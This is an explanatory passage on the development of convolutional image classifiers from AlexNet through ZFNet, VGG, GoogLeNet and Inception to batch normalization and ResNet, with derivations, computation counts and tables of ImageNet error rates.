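Altering the colours of the training images roughly imitates a change in the brightness or colour of the light, which does not change what the object is. It lowered top-1 error by more than one percentage point. The CPU prepared the altered images while the GPUs worked on the previous batch, so this added no training time.

The other countermeasure against overfitting was dropout. For each training image, the program sets the output of each unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half. Because any of the other units may be switched off, each unit has to learn something that is useful in many combinations. Each image in effect trains a different smaller network, and these networks all share weights. During testing, the program keeps all units and halves their outputs, which approximates an average over the smaller networks. Dropout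 roughly doubled the number of training steps. The team again reports "substantial overfitting" without it but gives no figure.

The team measured how much a larger network, normalization, overlapping pooling and colour changes each reduced top-1 error. These gains total at least 4.5 percentage points, though their effects may not simply add up. On the 2010 data, AlexNet's top-1 error was 8.2 points lower than the best published result. Dropout and random crops probably account for much of the remaining difference, because they made a network of this size usable, but the published experiments do not show how much.

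### A week on two graphics cards

Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times in batches of 128, or roughly 850,000 steps. The rule for each step adds two terms to plain gradient descent:

v ← 0.9 · v − 0.0005 · ε · w − ε · ∂L/∂w

w ← w + v

In each of AlexNet's weight updates, momentum carries over nine tenths of the previous step, and weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Researchers normally use weight decay to limit overfitting, but here it also reduced the error on the training images. The learning rate started at 0.01, and the team manually divided it by ten whenever the validation error stopped falling, which happened three times.

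Training AlexNet once took five to six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580 cards. The run took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, if a multiplication and its addition count as two operations and the backward pass takes twice as many as the forward pass. *Dive into Deep Learning* puts each card at 1.6 trillion operations per second, so the run used about a third of the cards' theoretical capacity. The same chapter estimates that training would have taken well over a month on a CPU of the time.

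According to the workshop slides, the images took up 27 gigabytes as ordinary JPEG files. While the graphics cards trained on one batch, the computer copied a second to their memory, distorted the images in a third and loaded a fourth from disk.

Krizhevsky's University of Toronto page shows that he had published convolution code for graphics processors by May 2010. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), published by the Computer History Museum, Sutskever believed that neural networks would improve with more data and in 2011 persuaded Krizhevsky to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky extended cuda-convnet, which he had already used on CIFAR-10, to run on several graphics processors. He spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Hinton credited Sutskever with the idea and Krizhevsky with making it work. Hinton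 reviewed Hsu's text and Krizhevsky supplied clarifications, so this account is largely the participants' own, given thirteen years later.

At five to six days per run, one such computer could complete 60 to 70 full runs in a year. Most of the experiments used the 2010 contest data, whose test labels were public, and ImageNet did not release the 2012 training images until June 16 of that year. After so much adjustment, a good score on the 2010 test set could partly reflect tuning to those images. The 2012 test labels were secret, so that year's result is more trustworthy.

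The team made cuda-convnet public in 2012, but Google owned the original AlexNet code after buying the three researchers' company, DNNresearch. Hsu asked Krizhevsky about a release in 2020, and after five years of negotiation the museum published the 2012 version on March 20, 2025. Part of the work was identifying the right version among many. Programs called AlexNet are often reconstructions from the paper. The version in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, follows a later paper by Krizhevsky and differs slightly from the original, and the textbook's version leaves out both the normalization step and the split. A parameter count or accuracy figure for "AlexNet" may therefore describe a somewhat different network.

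### 16.4% and 15.3%

SuperVision submitted two entries to the classification task. ImageNet lists a top-5 error rate of 16.422% for the first, which used only the images the contest provided, and 15.315% for the second, which also used ImageNet's autumn 2011 release of 15 million images in 22,000 categories.

| System | Training images | Test images | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 2010 contest | 2010 test set | 17.0% |
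| One network | 2012 contest | 2012 validation set | 18.2% |
| Five networks | 2012 contest | 2012 test set | 16.4% |
| One network with an extra layer | 2011 release, then 2012 contest | 2012 validation set | 16.6% |
| The five networks plus two with an extra layer | As above, combined | 2012 test set | 15.3% |
| Runner-up (University of Tokyo) | 2012 contest | 2012 test set | 26.2% |

In the abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) quote only the 15.3% and 26.2% error rates and do not mention the additional images, which probably explains why so many accounts give 15.3% as the plain contest result. The like-for-like comparison is 16.4% against 26.2%, a gap of 9.8 points. The difference between 16.4% and 15.3% does not isolate the effect of more data, because the 15.3% entry also included two more networks, each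 with a sixth convolutional layer. The abstract on the conference's page for the paper still gives an error of 18.9% on the 2010 data and 500,000 units instead of 650,000.

The entries behind SuperVision had similar error rates. The runner-up combined Fisher vectors from four kinds of hand-designed descriptors. The next seven entries, from three teams, were also based on Fisher vectors and had errors between 26.6% and 27.3%. Several strong groups had refined the same approach and reached nearly the same score, so SuperVision's lead is unlikely to be due to weak competition. In ImageNet's own analysis, SuperVision beat the runner-up on nearly every class. In the localization task, its error was 33.5% with the additional images and 34.2% without them, compared with 50.0% for a team from Oxford. Its lead over Oxford was consistent except on the 239 classes that were hardest to localize.

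AlexNet's advantage also held beyond the contest's classes. On an older release of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, a version of the network with a sixth convolutional layer had a top-5 error of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published result. The two results used different splits of training and test images, but Krizhevsky and colleagues judged that this made little difference.

### What was new about AlexNet

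Few of AlexNet's parts were new. LeNet already used learned convolutional filters, pooling, backpropagation and artificially distorted training images. The ReLU came from work by Nair and Hinton in 2010, and Hinton's group had described dropout a few months before the contest.

Convolutional networks on graphics processors also predated AlexNet. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) presented a fast version from the Swiss institute IDSIA. It had the lowest published error rates on three benchmarks, with 0.35% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 2.53% on NORB, a set of object images, and 19.51% on CIFAR-10. A year later, still before AlexNet, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) described training several networks on differently prepared versions of the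 images and averaging their predictions. Hsu credits the group's network, known as DanNet, with winning four image recognition contests. In a 2011 contest on traffic signs, it made half as many errors as people and a sixth as many as the best method without a neural network.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the group, reported these traffic sign results in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) and classed the ImageNet winner as a variant of his group's networks. He had an obvious interest in making that claim, but it has a real basis. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite the Swiss work and call their own split design "somewhat similar" to it, except that their two halves exchange data during training while the Swiss columns are independent. Convolutional networks had therefore been trained on graphics processors, and had won image contests that way, before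 AlexNet.

The earlier benchmarks, however, had only tens of thousands of small images, 32 by 32 pixels in the case of CIFAR-10. AlexNet took inputs with 49 times as many pixels and was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many researchers doubted that a network could learn to recognize objects in ordinary photographs from labelled examples alone, and good results on digits and traffic signs did little to change their minds. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that neural networks offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

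The Swiss group did not enter the 2012 classification task, so there is no direct comparison of DanNet and AlexNet on the contest's images. With more filters and a few more months of work, DanNet might have come close to AlexNet, or it might have overfitted without dropout. In their closing remarks of 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues give much of the credit to the people who had developed convolutional networks over many years, and call the ImageNet dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

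## VGG and GoogLeNet: two ways to build a deeper network

AlexNet won by a wide margin, but its designers could not say why its first filters should be 11 pixels wide or move in steps of four. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus looked for faults in the design by running a trained network in reverse. They picked one strong value in a feature map, set everything else in that layer to zero, and undid the layers one at a time. To undo pooling, they returned each value to the position where the pooling layer had found the maximum. To undo a convolution, they applied the same filters, flipped. The resulting image showed the pattern in the photograph that had caused the strong value.

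The second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The reconstructions showed that one map in the fifth layer was responding to the grass in the background of nine patches that otherwise seemed to have nothing in common.

AlexNet's first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. They also moved four pixels at a time, which was too coarse a step for the fine patterns and produced false patterns in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two. The top-5 error of a single network on the validation images fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%. Better filters may not explain all of the improvement, because the new network also reconnected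 the layers that AlexNet had split between two processors, and its first layer needs about 171 million multiplications per image instead of 105 million.

This network, later known as ZFNet, is easy to confuse with the winner of the 2013 contest. Russakovsky and colleagues list the entry by Zeiler and Fergus in third place, at 13.5%. The winner, at 11.7%, was Clarifai, a separate entry by Zeiler, who had used the same visualizations to choose its architectures.

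Zeiler and Fergus also removed layers from their copy of AlexNet and retrained it each time. Removing two of the middle convolutional layers raised the top-5 error from 18.1% to 22.1%, and removing the two large fully connected layers raised it to 22.4%. Removing all four raised it to 50.1%. They concluded that the network's overall depth mattered more than any one part. Removing only the second fully connected layer, with its 16.8 million weights, raised the error by just 0.3 points. These results suggested adding layers and using fewer weights in the fully connected ones. The two best entries of 2014, VGG and GoogLeNet, both added layers, but only GoogLeNet also cut the fully connected weights.

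### VGG

VGG is named after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) wanted to measure the effect of depth, so they kept the rest of the design as simple and constant as they could. Nearly every convolutional layer uses 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, with a border of zeros that keeps the grid the same size. Five pooling layers halve the grid, from 224 by 224 down to 7 by 7. The number of channels starts at 64 and doubles after each pooling layer until it reaches 512. Three fully connected layers follow, as in AlexNet.

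Small filters see little of the image, but a stack of them sees more. A value in the first 3 by 3 layer depends on a 3 by 3 patch of the input. A value in the second layer depends on a 3 by 3 patch of those values, and the outer ones each reach one pixel further, so together they cover 5 by 5 pixels of the input. A third layer widens this to 7 by 7. For layers with C channels going in and C coming out, the number of weights is

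three 3 × 3 layers: 3 · (3 · 3 · C · C) = 27C²

one 7 × 7 layer: 7 · 7 · C · C = 49C²

With 256 channels, a stack of three 3 by 3 layers has 1.8 million weights, compared with 3.2 million for a single 7 by 7 layer, and the number of multiplications falls in the same proportion. The stack also applies a ReLU three times instead of once, so it can compute more complicated functions of the same patch. But it cannot reproduce every possible 7 by 7 filter. Simonyan and Zisserman regard this restriction as a form of regularization, which helps prevent overfitting.

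They tested the idea on a 13-layer network by replacing each pair of 3 by 3 layers with a single 5 by 5 layer. The top-1 error rose by 7 percentage points. The shallower network had slightly more weights, so a lack of weights does not explain the increase. It did about a fifth less computation, which may explain a small part of the increase.

The main VGG experiment compared networks of 11 to 19 layers. The error rates below are for single networks on the validation set, with the shorter side of every image scaled to 256 pixels in training and testing. The multiplication counts are calculated from the published layer sizes for an input of 224 by 224 pixels.

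| Layers | Change from the row above | Parameters (millions) | Multiplications (billions) | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | | 133 | 7.6 | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| 13 | Two more 3 × 3 layers | 133 | 11.3 | 28.7% | 9.9% |
| 16 | Three more layers, with 1 × 1 filters | 134 | 11.8 | 28.1% | 9.4% |
| 16 (VGG-16) | The same three layers with 3 × 3 filters | 138 | 15.5 | 27.0% | 8.8% |
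| 19 (VGG-19) | Three more 3 × 3 layers | 144 | 19.6 | 27.3% | 9.0% |

Simonyan and Zisserman write that the error falls as depth increases from 11 layers to 19, but in this comparison the 19-layer network did slightly worse than VGG-16. When they randomly varied the size of the training images between 256 and 512 pixels, VGG-16 had a top-5 error of 8.1% and the 19-layer network had 8.0%. So adding layers had stopped helping by about 16 layers, and a year later the ResNet team found that much deeper plain networks do worse. Varying the image size lowered VGG-16's top-1 error by 1.4 points, more than half as much as going from 11 layers to 16 did.

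The table does not isolate the effect of depth, since VGG-16 also does twice as much computation as the 11-layer network. The test with 5 by 5 filters is better evidence about depth. Simonyan and Zisserman also tried AlexNet's normalization step on the 11-layer network and found no benefit, although Krizhevsky and colleagues had credited it with lowering error by 1.4 points.

Most of VGG-16's parameters have little to do with its depth. The last pooling layer puts out 512 maps of 7 by 7, and the first fully connected layer links each of these values to 4,096 units:

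7 × 7 × 512 × 4,096 = 102,760,448

That layer holds 74% of the network's 138 million parameters and does less than 1% of its multiplications. The 13 convolutional layers together have 14.7 million parameters, which is also why the parameter count in the table hardly changes while the computation more than doubles.

Training one VGG network took two to three weeks on four graphics processors. In the deeper versions, badly chosen initial weights made the gradients unstable and stalled learning. The team therefore trained the 11-layer network first and copied the weights from its first four convolutional layers and its fully connected layers into the deeper ones. After submitting the paper, they found that a better rule for choosing random initial weights made this unnecessary.

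### GoogLeNet

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), from Google and its university partners, designed most of the networks in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* to stay within about 1.5 billion multiplications per image, so that they would be practical to use. Enlarging a network is the obvious way to improve it, but doubling the filters in two successive layers quadruples the computation in the second. If many of the added weights end up close to zero, most of that computation is wasted.

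In theory, a network could leave out the useless connections. The team drew on a theoretical result by Arora and colleagues that, under strict conditions, one can build a good sparse network layer by layer by grouping units whose outputs are correlated. But processors handle such irregular calculations poorly, and the team wrote that even a hundredfold reduction in arithmetic might bring no benefit. They therefore looked for a block of ordinary dense layers that would approximate the sparse pattern. They called it Inception, after the *Network In Network* paper and the internet meme "we need to go deeper". The name GoogLeNet is a tribute to LeNet. The team also warned that the network's success did not show that the theory behind it was right.

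The most important component is the 1 by 1 convolution, which *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) introduced. At each position, a 1 by 1 filter takes a weighted sum of all the channels there, without using neighbouring pixels, then adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Lin and colleagues placed such layers after ordinary convolutions so that the network could compute more complicated functions of each patch. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, their network had an error of 10.41%, against 11.68% for the best earlier result. GoogLeNet uses 1 by 1 convolutions mainly to save computation. A layer of 16 such filters reduces 192 channels to 16, so the larger filters that follow have much less to process.

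An Inception module sends its input through four branches side by side:

- a 1 by 1 convolution
- a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the channels, then a 3 by 3 convolution
- a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the channels, then a 5 by 5 convolution
- max pooling, then a 1 by 1 convolution

The module stacks the resulting feature maps into one output, so the next layer receives fine and coarse patterns together. In the first module, the branches produce 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, or 256 in all. Without the 1 by 1 convolution after pooling, the pooling branch would pass on all 192 of its input channels, and the output would grow with every module.

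The 5 by 5 branch of this first module shows how much the reduction saves. Its input has 192 channels on a 28 by 28 grid, and it puts out 32. Done directly, it would need

5 × 5 × 192 × 32 × 28 × 28 ≈ 120.4 million multiplications

With a reduction to 16 channels first, it needs

1 × 1 × 192 × 16 × 28 × 28 ≈ 2.4 million

5 × 5 × 16 × 32 × 28 × 28 ≈ 10.0 million

or about 12.4 million in total, roughly a tenth. The entire module, with all four branches, costs 128 million, little more than the 5 by 5 branch would have cost alone. The price is that 192 numbers at each position have to fit into 16. The team expected this to lose little, because even a short list of numbers can hold much of the information in an image patch.

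GoogLeNet starts with two ordinary convolutional layers with filters larger than one pixel, followed by nine Inception modules, and counts as 22 layers deep. It avoids VGG's huge fully connected layer. The last module outputs 1,024 maps of 7 by 7, and the network averages each map, which uses no weights and leaves 1,024 numbers. One fully connected layer with about a million weights then produces the class scores.

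This global average pooling also came from Lin and colleagues, who had used one map per class and fed the averages straight into the softmax. On CIFAR-10, their network had an error of 10.41% with averaging, compared with 11.59% with a fully connected layer and 10.88% when dropout was added to that layer. In a more conventional network, averaging did slightly worse than a fully connected layer with dropout (16.46% against 15.99%). Szegedy and colleagues report that averaging raised GoogLeNet's top-1 accuracy by about 0.6 points, but that they still needed dropout.

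With 22 layers, the team worried that gradients would be too weak by the time they reached the first ones. They attached two small extra classifiers to modules in the middle of the network. These auxiliary classifiers predict the same 1,000 classes, and training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_final + 0.3 · L_aux1 + 0.3 · L_aux2

The middle layers thus receive a gradient from a nearby classifier as well as from the end of the network. The team removed the extra classifiers after training, so they add no computation when the network is used.

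A year later, part of the same team found that this explanation was probably wrong. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) trained networks with and without the extra branches. Progress was almost identical until late in training, when the version with the branches ended slightly ahead. If the branches had helped the early layers to learn, the difference should have appeared early. Removing the lower branch also did no harm. The team now thought that the branches worked as regularizers.

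### Accuracy for one network and for seven

GoogLeNet's 6.7% error and VGG's 7.3% in the 2014 contest each came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. The errors below are for single networks on the validation set, with predictions averaged over many crops or sizes of each image.

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 16 | 22 |
| Parameters | 61 million | 138 million | 6.8 million |
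| Multiplications per 224-pixel input | 0.7 billion | 15.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Top-5 error, one network | 18.2% | 7.2% | 7.9% |
| Top-5 error, contest ensemble | 16.4% | 7.3% | 6.7% |

VGG's contest ensemble also included 19-layer networks. GoogLeNet's parameter count is the sum over its published layers. Szegedy and colleagues wrote in 2014 that GoogLeNet had 12 times fewer parameters than AlexNet, which would mean about 5 million, but according to their layer table it had nine times fewer.

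The ranking of VGG and GoogLeNet depends on whether one compares single networks or combinations of them. The best single VGG network, with 19 layers, had a test error of 7.0%, 0.9 percentage points lower than a single GoogLeNet. It also beat VGG's own contest entry, because by the deadline the team had trained most of its networks at one fixed image size. The team later combined just two networks trained on varied sizes and reached 6.8%, almost the same as the winner's error.

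GoogLeNet depended more on averaging. Szegedy and colleagues break down its error on the validation images:

| Networks | Crops per image | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.07% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.15% |
| 1 | 144 | 7.89% |
| 7 | 1 | 8.09% |
| 7 | 10 | 7.62% |
| 7 | 144 | 6.67% |

The 144 crops come from resizing the image to four sizes, taking three squares from each size and six crops from each square, and adding the mirror images. Averaging over crops and networks cut the error by a third but required 1,008 passes through a network for every photograph. The team noted that real applications may not need so many crops. Six of the seven networks had the same architecture, and all seven started from the same initial weights by mistake. They differed mainly in how the program sampled the training images, which was evidently enough for some of their errors to differ.

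One VGG network was more accurate than one GoogLeNet, but an ensemble of seven GoogLeNets was more accurate still and needed about half as much computation as the single VGG. The best single-network VGG result used 150 crops of each photograph and also ran the network across the whole image at several sizes. The crops alone take VGG-19 about 2.9 trillion multiplications per photograph, while all 1,008 passes of the GoogLeNet ensemble take about 1.5 trillion.

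### Why researchers preferred VGG for reuse

In the years after the contest, researchers built on VGG more often than on GoogLeNet, even though GoogLeNet needed less computation. This was partly because VGG was easy to understand and change. Its convolutional part repeats a single kind of layer, whereas each Inception module has six separate filter counts to choose. Szegedy and colleagues conceded in 2015 that VGG had "the compelling feature of architectural simplicity" and that GoogLeNet was harder to modify. They added that the 2014 GoogLeNet paper had not clearly explained the reasons for its design decisions, so others could not easily adapt the network and keep it efficient. Doubling the number of filters in every layer, for instance, quadruples the computation. The same is true of VGG, but the main reason to choose GoogLeNet was that it needed less computation.

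GoogLeNet's training procedure was also hard to copy. The Google team had kept changing its image sampling in the months before the contest, sometimes in the middle of training, and wrote that it could not say which method worked best. The Oxford team followed AlexNet's procedure with few changes and released the trained versions of its two best networks. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015), which compared networks with human vision, used the 19-layer network from Oxford's website. Other papers kept VGG's layout but changed its size. *Handwritten Bangla Character Recognition Using The State-of-Art Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), for example, describes a version of VGG-16 with fewer feature maps per layer.

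VGG's features also seemed to work better on other tasks. Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, adapted three contest networks to label every pixel of an image with a class. They measured mean intersection over union, which divides the number of correctly labelled pixels in each class by the number that belong to the class in the true labels, the prediction or both, then averages over the classes. On PASCAL VOC 2011, VGG-16 scored 56.0, GoogLeNet 42.5 and AlexNet 39.8. VGG-16 was slower than GoogLeNet, taking 100 milliseconds per image instead of 20.

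The 13.5-point gap is much larger than any difference in their classification results, but the comparison somewhat favored VGG. Shelhamer and colleagues used the public VGG weights but trained their own reconstruction of GoogLeNet, with fewer image distortions. Their version had a top-5 error of 11.6% on ImageNet, compared with 10.1% for the original on a single crop. This probably explains some of the gap, but the experiment doesn't show how much. VGG was still the practical choice for researchers at the time because a good version was ready to download.

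Efficiency mattered less in this setting. A research group that fine-tunes a network on a few thousand images can usually accept a tenth of a second per image. But for a company with billions of images, or for a program on a phone, a tenfold increase in computation can make a network unusable. Szegedy and colleagues cite face recognition and the classification of shop fronts in street photographs as large-scale uses of Inception networks.

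### Later Inception versions

The 2015 revision, Inception-v3, adopted VGG's main idea. Szegedy and colleagues replaced each 5 by 5 convolution with two 3 by 3 convolutions, which reduced the weights per pair of channels from 25 to 18. They also replaced the 7 by 7 convolution at the start with three 3 by 3 ones. They confirmed that the extra ReLU between the two small layers is useful, since removing it in one experiment lowered top-1 accuracy from 77.2% to 76.2%.

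They then went further than VGG by splitting some filters into a row and a column. A 1 by 7 filter followed by a 7 by 1 filter covers a 7 by 7 patch with 14 weights per pair of channels instead of 49. This worked badly in early layers but well on grids of about 12 to 20 positions per side. The new network kept the parallel branches, the 1 by 1 reductions, the average pooling and one auxiliary classifier. The classifier now used batch normalization, which the team had added to Inception earlier that year.

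Inception-v3 had a top-5 error of 5.6% with one network and one crop, compared with 10.07% for GoogLeNet. It used just under 25 million parameters and about 5 billion multiplications, a third as many multiplications as VGG-16. The 2015 Inception-v3 paper lists GoogLeNet's single-crop error as 9.2%, but this matches the original ten-crop result, so the improvement was larger than the paper's figures indicate.

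Some of Inception's complexity turned out to be unnecessary. Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues (2016) explain in *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* that Google's older training software had made them split networks into parts that each fitted in one machine's memory. They had tuned the layer sizes to balance the work between these parts, then left earlier choices in place while they experimented with others. New software removed the constraint, and Inception-v4 uses the same module throughout each grid size. Its single-crop error was 5.0%. A version that needed a similar amount of computation, but added each module's input to its output as ResNet does, reached 4.9% and trained faster.

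The name "Inception-v2" refers to an early form of Inception-v3 in the 2015 paper, but to the first batch-normalized network in the 2016 paper. Both 2016 designs, Inception-v4 and its residual counterpart, remain in use. *Deep Learning galaxy cluster's structural parameters from Weak Lensing observations* (2026) adapts them to measure galaxy clusters and changes the first stage of Inception-v4 to accept larger images.

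## ResNet and the training of very deep networks

VGG stopped improving beyond about 16 layers. One suspected cause was that signals shrink or grow as they pass through many layers. In early 2015, researchers at Microsoft and Google published two ways to control this. Both made deep networks easier to train, but very deep ones still did worse than shallower ones. In December 2015, the Microsoft team overcame this problem with a small change to the network design and trained a 152-layer network on ImageNet.

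### Signals that shrink or grow

If every layer multiplies the typical size of its input by a factor r, 30 layers multiply it by r³⁰, which is about a billionth if r is 0.5 and about a billion if r is 2. The gradient can shrink or grow in the same way as it passes back from the output. If it shrinks, the early layers hardly learn, and if it grows, the weights overflow.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out this factor for layers with ReLUs. Each output y is a weighted sum of n inputs, where n is 9 times the number of incoming channels for a 3 by 3 filter. With random weights of mean zero, the variance of the sum is n times the variance of the weights times the mean square of the inputs. The ReLU before the layer sets about half of the values to zero and so halves that mean square:

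Var(y_l) = ½ · n_l · Var(w_l) · Var(y_{l−1})

The variance stays the same from layer to layer if ½ · n · Var(w) = 1. The initial weights should therefore come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of

√(2/n)

The calculation for the gradient is almost identical, except that n counts outgoing rather than incoming channels. Either version works, because in ordinary designs the two differ only by a modest factor over the whole network.

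AlexNet had drawn its initial weights with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01. For VGG's 13-layer network, the new rule gives 0.059 in layers with 64 filters and 0.021 in layers with 512. If every layer uses 0.01 instead, the gradient shrinks about 17,000 times too much between the tenth convolutional layer and the second. This may be why the Oxford team had to start its deeper networks from the weights of a shallower one.

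An older rule, by Glorot and Bengio, used √(1/n) and did not account for the ReLU, so signals shrank by a factor of √2 per layer. A 22-layer network converged with either rule, though its error began to fall earlier with the new one, while a 30-layer network converged only with the new rule.

But the 30-layer network had a top-1 error of 38.6%, compared with 33.8% for a 14-layer network of the same type. The Microsoft team therefore made its large networks wider instead of deeper. Going from 19 to 22 layers left the top-5 error of a single network almost unchanged (6.28% and 6.27%), while adding filters to the 22-layer version reduced it to 5.71%. The team also replaced the ReLU's flat part with a learned slope, which lowered the top-1 error of the 14-layer network by 1.2 points. An ensemble of six networks reached 4.94% on the test set. The paper's subtitle describes this as surpassing human-level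 performance, but the lead over Karpathy's 5.1% is well within the uncertainty of his score.

### Batch normalization

Careful initialization controls the size of signals only at the start, since training then changes the weights. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, built the correction into the network. During training, the program takes all the values of a feature map, across every position and every image in the batch, and computes their mean μ and variance σ². It then replaces each value x with y:

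x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ · x̂ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, one pair per feature map, and they can restore the original scale and offset if that works better. After training, the network uses averages from the training data in place of μ and σ², so its prediction for one photograph doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

Doubling all the weights of a normalized layer leaves its output practically unchanged, because normalization divides each value's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, and both double. The gradient for those weights halves, so larger weights get smaller updates, which makes it safer to train with a high learning rate.

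Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on a version of GoogLeNet with 13.6 million parameters. The accuracies below are for one network and one crop.

| Version | Training steps to reach 72.2% | Best top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalization | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalization, 5 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
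| Batch normalization, 30 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The abstract's claim of 14 times fewer training steps refers to the third row. Batch normalization alone reduced the steps by a factor of 2.3. The other changes included removing dropout, weakening the weight decay and distorting the images less. Some of the gain from the higher learning rate was still due to batch normalization, since the original network's parameters overflowed when the team multiplied its rate by five. An ensemble of six normalized networks had a top-5 test error of 4.82%.

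Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the faster training to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. As one layer learns, the distribution of its outputs changes, and the next layer has to keep adapting. In their experiment with a small network trained on MNIST, batch normalization made these distributions steadier and the network learned faster. The experiment did not show that the first effect caused the second, and they left batch normalization's exact effect on gradients to further study.

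### The degradation problem

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, the Microsoft team used both remedies in plain networks of 18 and 34 layers. Like VGG, these networks use 3 by 3 filters and double the number of channels whenever the grid halves. They shrink the grid mostly with convolutions that move two pixels at a time, and end with global average pooling and a single fully connected layer. The 34-layer network needs 3.6 billion multiplications per image, 18% of what VGG-19 needs. The team then trained the same networks with residual connections, which add the input of each pair of layers to that pair's output. The table gives top-1 errors on the validation images, averaged over ten crops.

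| Layers | Plain | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Without residual connections, the 34-layer network's error on the validation images was 0.6 points higher than the shallower network's. Its error on the training images was also higher throughout training. Overfitting was therefore not the cause, because a network that overfits does well on its training images. The team called this effect degradation. On CIFAR-10, training error also rose as plain networks went from 20 to 56 layers, and a plain network with 110 layers misclassified more than 60% of the images.

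This is odd, because the 34-layer network could match the 18-layer network's training error by copying its layers and having the 16 extra layers pass their input on unchanged. The 34-layer network can therefore represent a better solution than the one gradient descent found.

The team considered vanishing gradients an unlikely explanation. Batch normalization kept the forward signals from dying out, and the gradients had healthy sizes when the team checked them. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem. The researchers guessed that deep plain networks may converge exponentially slowly, but left the cause to future work.

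### The residual block

If a group of layers should ideally compute some function H(x), a residual network has them compute only the difference F(x) = H(x) − x. The block then adds its input back:

y = x + F(x)

In the 18- and 34-layer networks, F consists of two 3 by 3 convolutions, each with batch normalization, with a ReLU between them. Another ReLU follows the addition. If F outputs zero, the block passes its input on unchanged, since the previous ReLU has already removed any negative values. Plain layers had difficulty learning to do this, but a residual block only requires F to be small.

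The residual connection has no weights and requires only an addition. The plain and residual networks in the table thus have the same depth and number of parameters and practically the same computation, so the 3.5-point difference at 34 layers is good evidence that the connection caused it. At 18 layers the residual network was no more accurate, but it learned faster at first.

The addition works only if x and F(x) have the same shape. Where the number of channels increases, the shortcut can either pad x with zeros or apply a 1 by 1 convolution to it. The 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 25.0% with zeros and 24.5% with convolutions at these points. Using convolutions on all shortcuts reduced the error to 24.2%, but the team judged this gain too small to justify the extra weights and computation.

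For deeper networks, the team used a bottleneck block with three layers. The first reduces 256 channels to 64, the second applies 3 by 3 filters to these, and the third restores 256 channels:

1 × 1 × 256 × 64 = 16,384 weights

3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights

1 × 1 × 64 × 256 = 16,384 weights

The bottleneck block has 69,632 weights in total. Two 3 by 3 layers with 256 channels throughout would need 2 × (3 × 3 × 256 × 256) = 1,179,648 weights, about 17 times as many. ResNet-34 uses two 3 by 3 layers with 64 channels at this stage, or 73,728 weights. The bottleneck block has slightly fewer weights than that, but it has one more layer and passes four times as many channels to the next block. GoogLeNet had already used 1 by 1 convolutions to save computation in this way. An unweighted shortcut is especially valuable here because a 1 by 1 convolution between the two 256-channel ends would add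 65,536 weights, nearly doubling the number in the block.

Replacing every two-layer block of ResNet-34 with a bottleneck block produces ResNet-50. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have more of these blocks, mostly where the feature maps are 14 by 14. The error rates below are for single networks on the validation images, and the parameter counts are calculated from the published layer sizes.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiplications (billions) | Top-1 error, ten crops | Top-5 error, ten crops | Top-5 error, several image sizes |
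|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 | 3.6 | 24.5% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 3.8 | 22.9% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 7.6 | 21.8% | 6.1% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 11.3 | 21.4% | 5.7% | 4.5% |

ResNet-152 has about as many parameters as AlexNet and does less computation than VGG-16. Each increase in depth reduced error by less than the one before. From 101 layers to 152, computation rises by about half while top-1 error falls by only 0.3 points. The step from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 gives the largest improvement in the table relative to the added computation, lowering error by 1.7 points for 6% more computation. However, ResNet-50 also has wider connections between blocks, so depth may not explain all of the gain. These figures come from the 2015 training recipe, and newer recipes have made the same ResNet-50 considerably more accurate.

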